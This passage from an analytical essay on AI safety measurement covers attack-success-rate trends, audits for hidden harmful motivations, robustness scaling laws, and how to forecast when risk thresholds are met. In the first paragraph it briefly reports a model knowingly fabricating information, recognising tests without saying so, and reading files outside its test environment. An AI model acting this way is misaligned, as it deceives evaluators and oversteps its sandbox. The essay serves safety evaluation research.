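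Even this rough target makes progress easier to judge. In the auditing test that Anthropic reported in May 2026, AI agents using its new interpretability tool found a hidden harmful motivation 12–15% of the time, well short of half. The test covered one difficult kind of problem, and others may be easier. In September, Anthropic wrote that its analyses of model internals had revealed cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 knowingly fabricated information or recognised a test without mentioning it. But outside evaluators, rather than Anthropic's own evaluations, had caught several recent incidents, including one in which the model read files outside its test environment.

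More than half might not be enough. In the earlier example of an audit for harmful goals, a 50% detection rate only halved the risk, and the developer needed 90%. Amodei's goal could be a good research milestone without being a sufficiency threshold.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest target, which is human accuracy. The paper studies image classifiers under attacks that change each pixel very slightly, and fits curves that predict accuracy from model size, data and training compute. Its best classifier was right on 74% of the attacked images. Based on a small experiment, the paper estimates that people would reach about 90% rather than 100%, because some attacks alter an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

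The curves projected that accuracy would rise slowly and level off at about 90%. Because the target was also 90%, the researchers could conclude that matching people through scale alone would be impractical. They could not have concluded this without a target value. Turning this result into a date would also require a forecast of how much compute will be available, since the curves don't include time. Later in 2024, *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues) raised the same classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3% by changing its internal activations instead of increasing scale, which still left most of the gap to 90%.

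Human accuracy is an easy target to justify in research, but it isn't a measure of acceptable risk. A classifier that matched human accuracy would still be wrong on a tenth of the attacked images, which might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for identifying pedestrians.

### What a trend can do without a target

Researchers can reasonably reply that they never promised a date and use trends only to find out which methods work. In the original coding test of Fable 5.1 in September, for example, 9.26% of attack attempts succeeded, far more than against Sonnet 5. Anthropic found that a classifier meant to block hacking requests had sent 95% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8, and that all the successful attacks had gone through this model. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic can use this finding to decide what to fix, whatever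 the tolerated rate is.

A trend can also show that progress has stalled. If a rate on a fixed test halved every 4 months for two years and then stayed at 0.3%, the developer would know that its methods had stopped lowering the rate. The risk might have reached an acceptable level before the stall or might still be far above it, but either way the developer would have a reason to try other methods.

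The best way to give dates is to publish a table like the one at the start of this section and let readers choose their own threshold. Each row is a conditional forecast, such as "if 0.1% is enough, then in 13 months", and can be accurate. The table helps more when the trend would cross the range of plausible thresholds quickly. In the earlier example of an agent that reads email and makes payments, uncertainty about the inputs put the maximum acceptable attack success rate anywhere between 0.03% and 33%. Even with a range this wide, if the current rate is 1% and halves every 4 months, the agent either meets its threshold already or will meet it within about 20 months.

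The same uncertainty matters much more when progress is slower. If the rate halves every two years, the last date is ten years away. If it halves every four months while exposure doubles every six, the last date is five years away. A developer can narrow the range of dates by improving its estimate of the threshold, which may be easier than improving the model. Publishing the table is therefore a good use of a trend, but it doesn't replace working on the target. Readers who lack the developer's data on exposure and harm can't sensibly choose a row.

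A developer can tell whether it is getting closer to the target without knowing the target's value. In the date formula, the target m* affects only the length of the wait. The wait ends only if the attack success rate halves faster than exposure doubles. If the rate halves every 4 months and the number of attacks doubles every 3, the number of successful attacks doubles every year, and the product is becoming more dangerous under any threshold based on a fixed total.

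Answering that question requires two trends, and developers publish only one. Anthropic collects new attacks partly by monitoring real use, so it presumably has some idea how fast their number is growing. It could publish that growth rate without revealing how any attack works or how much harm it will tolerate. It would also have to test each old system against each new set of attacks, as it did with Opus 4.5, so that the halving time reflects better protection rather than a different test.
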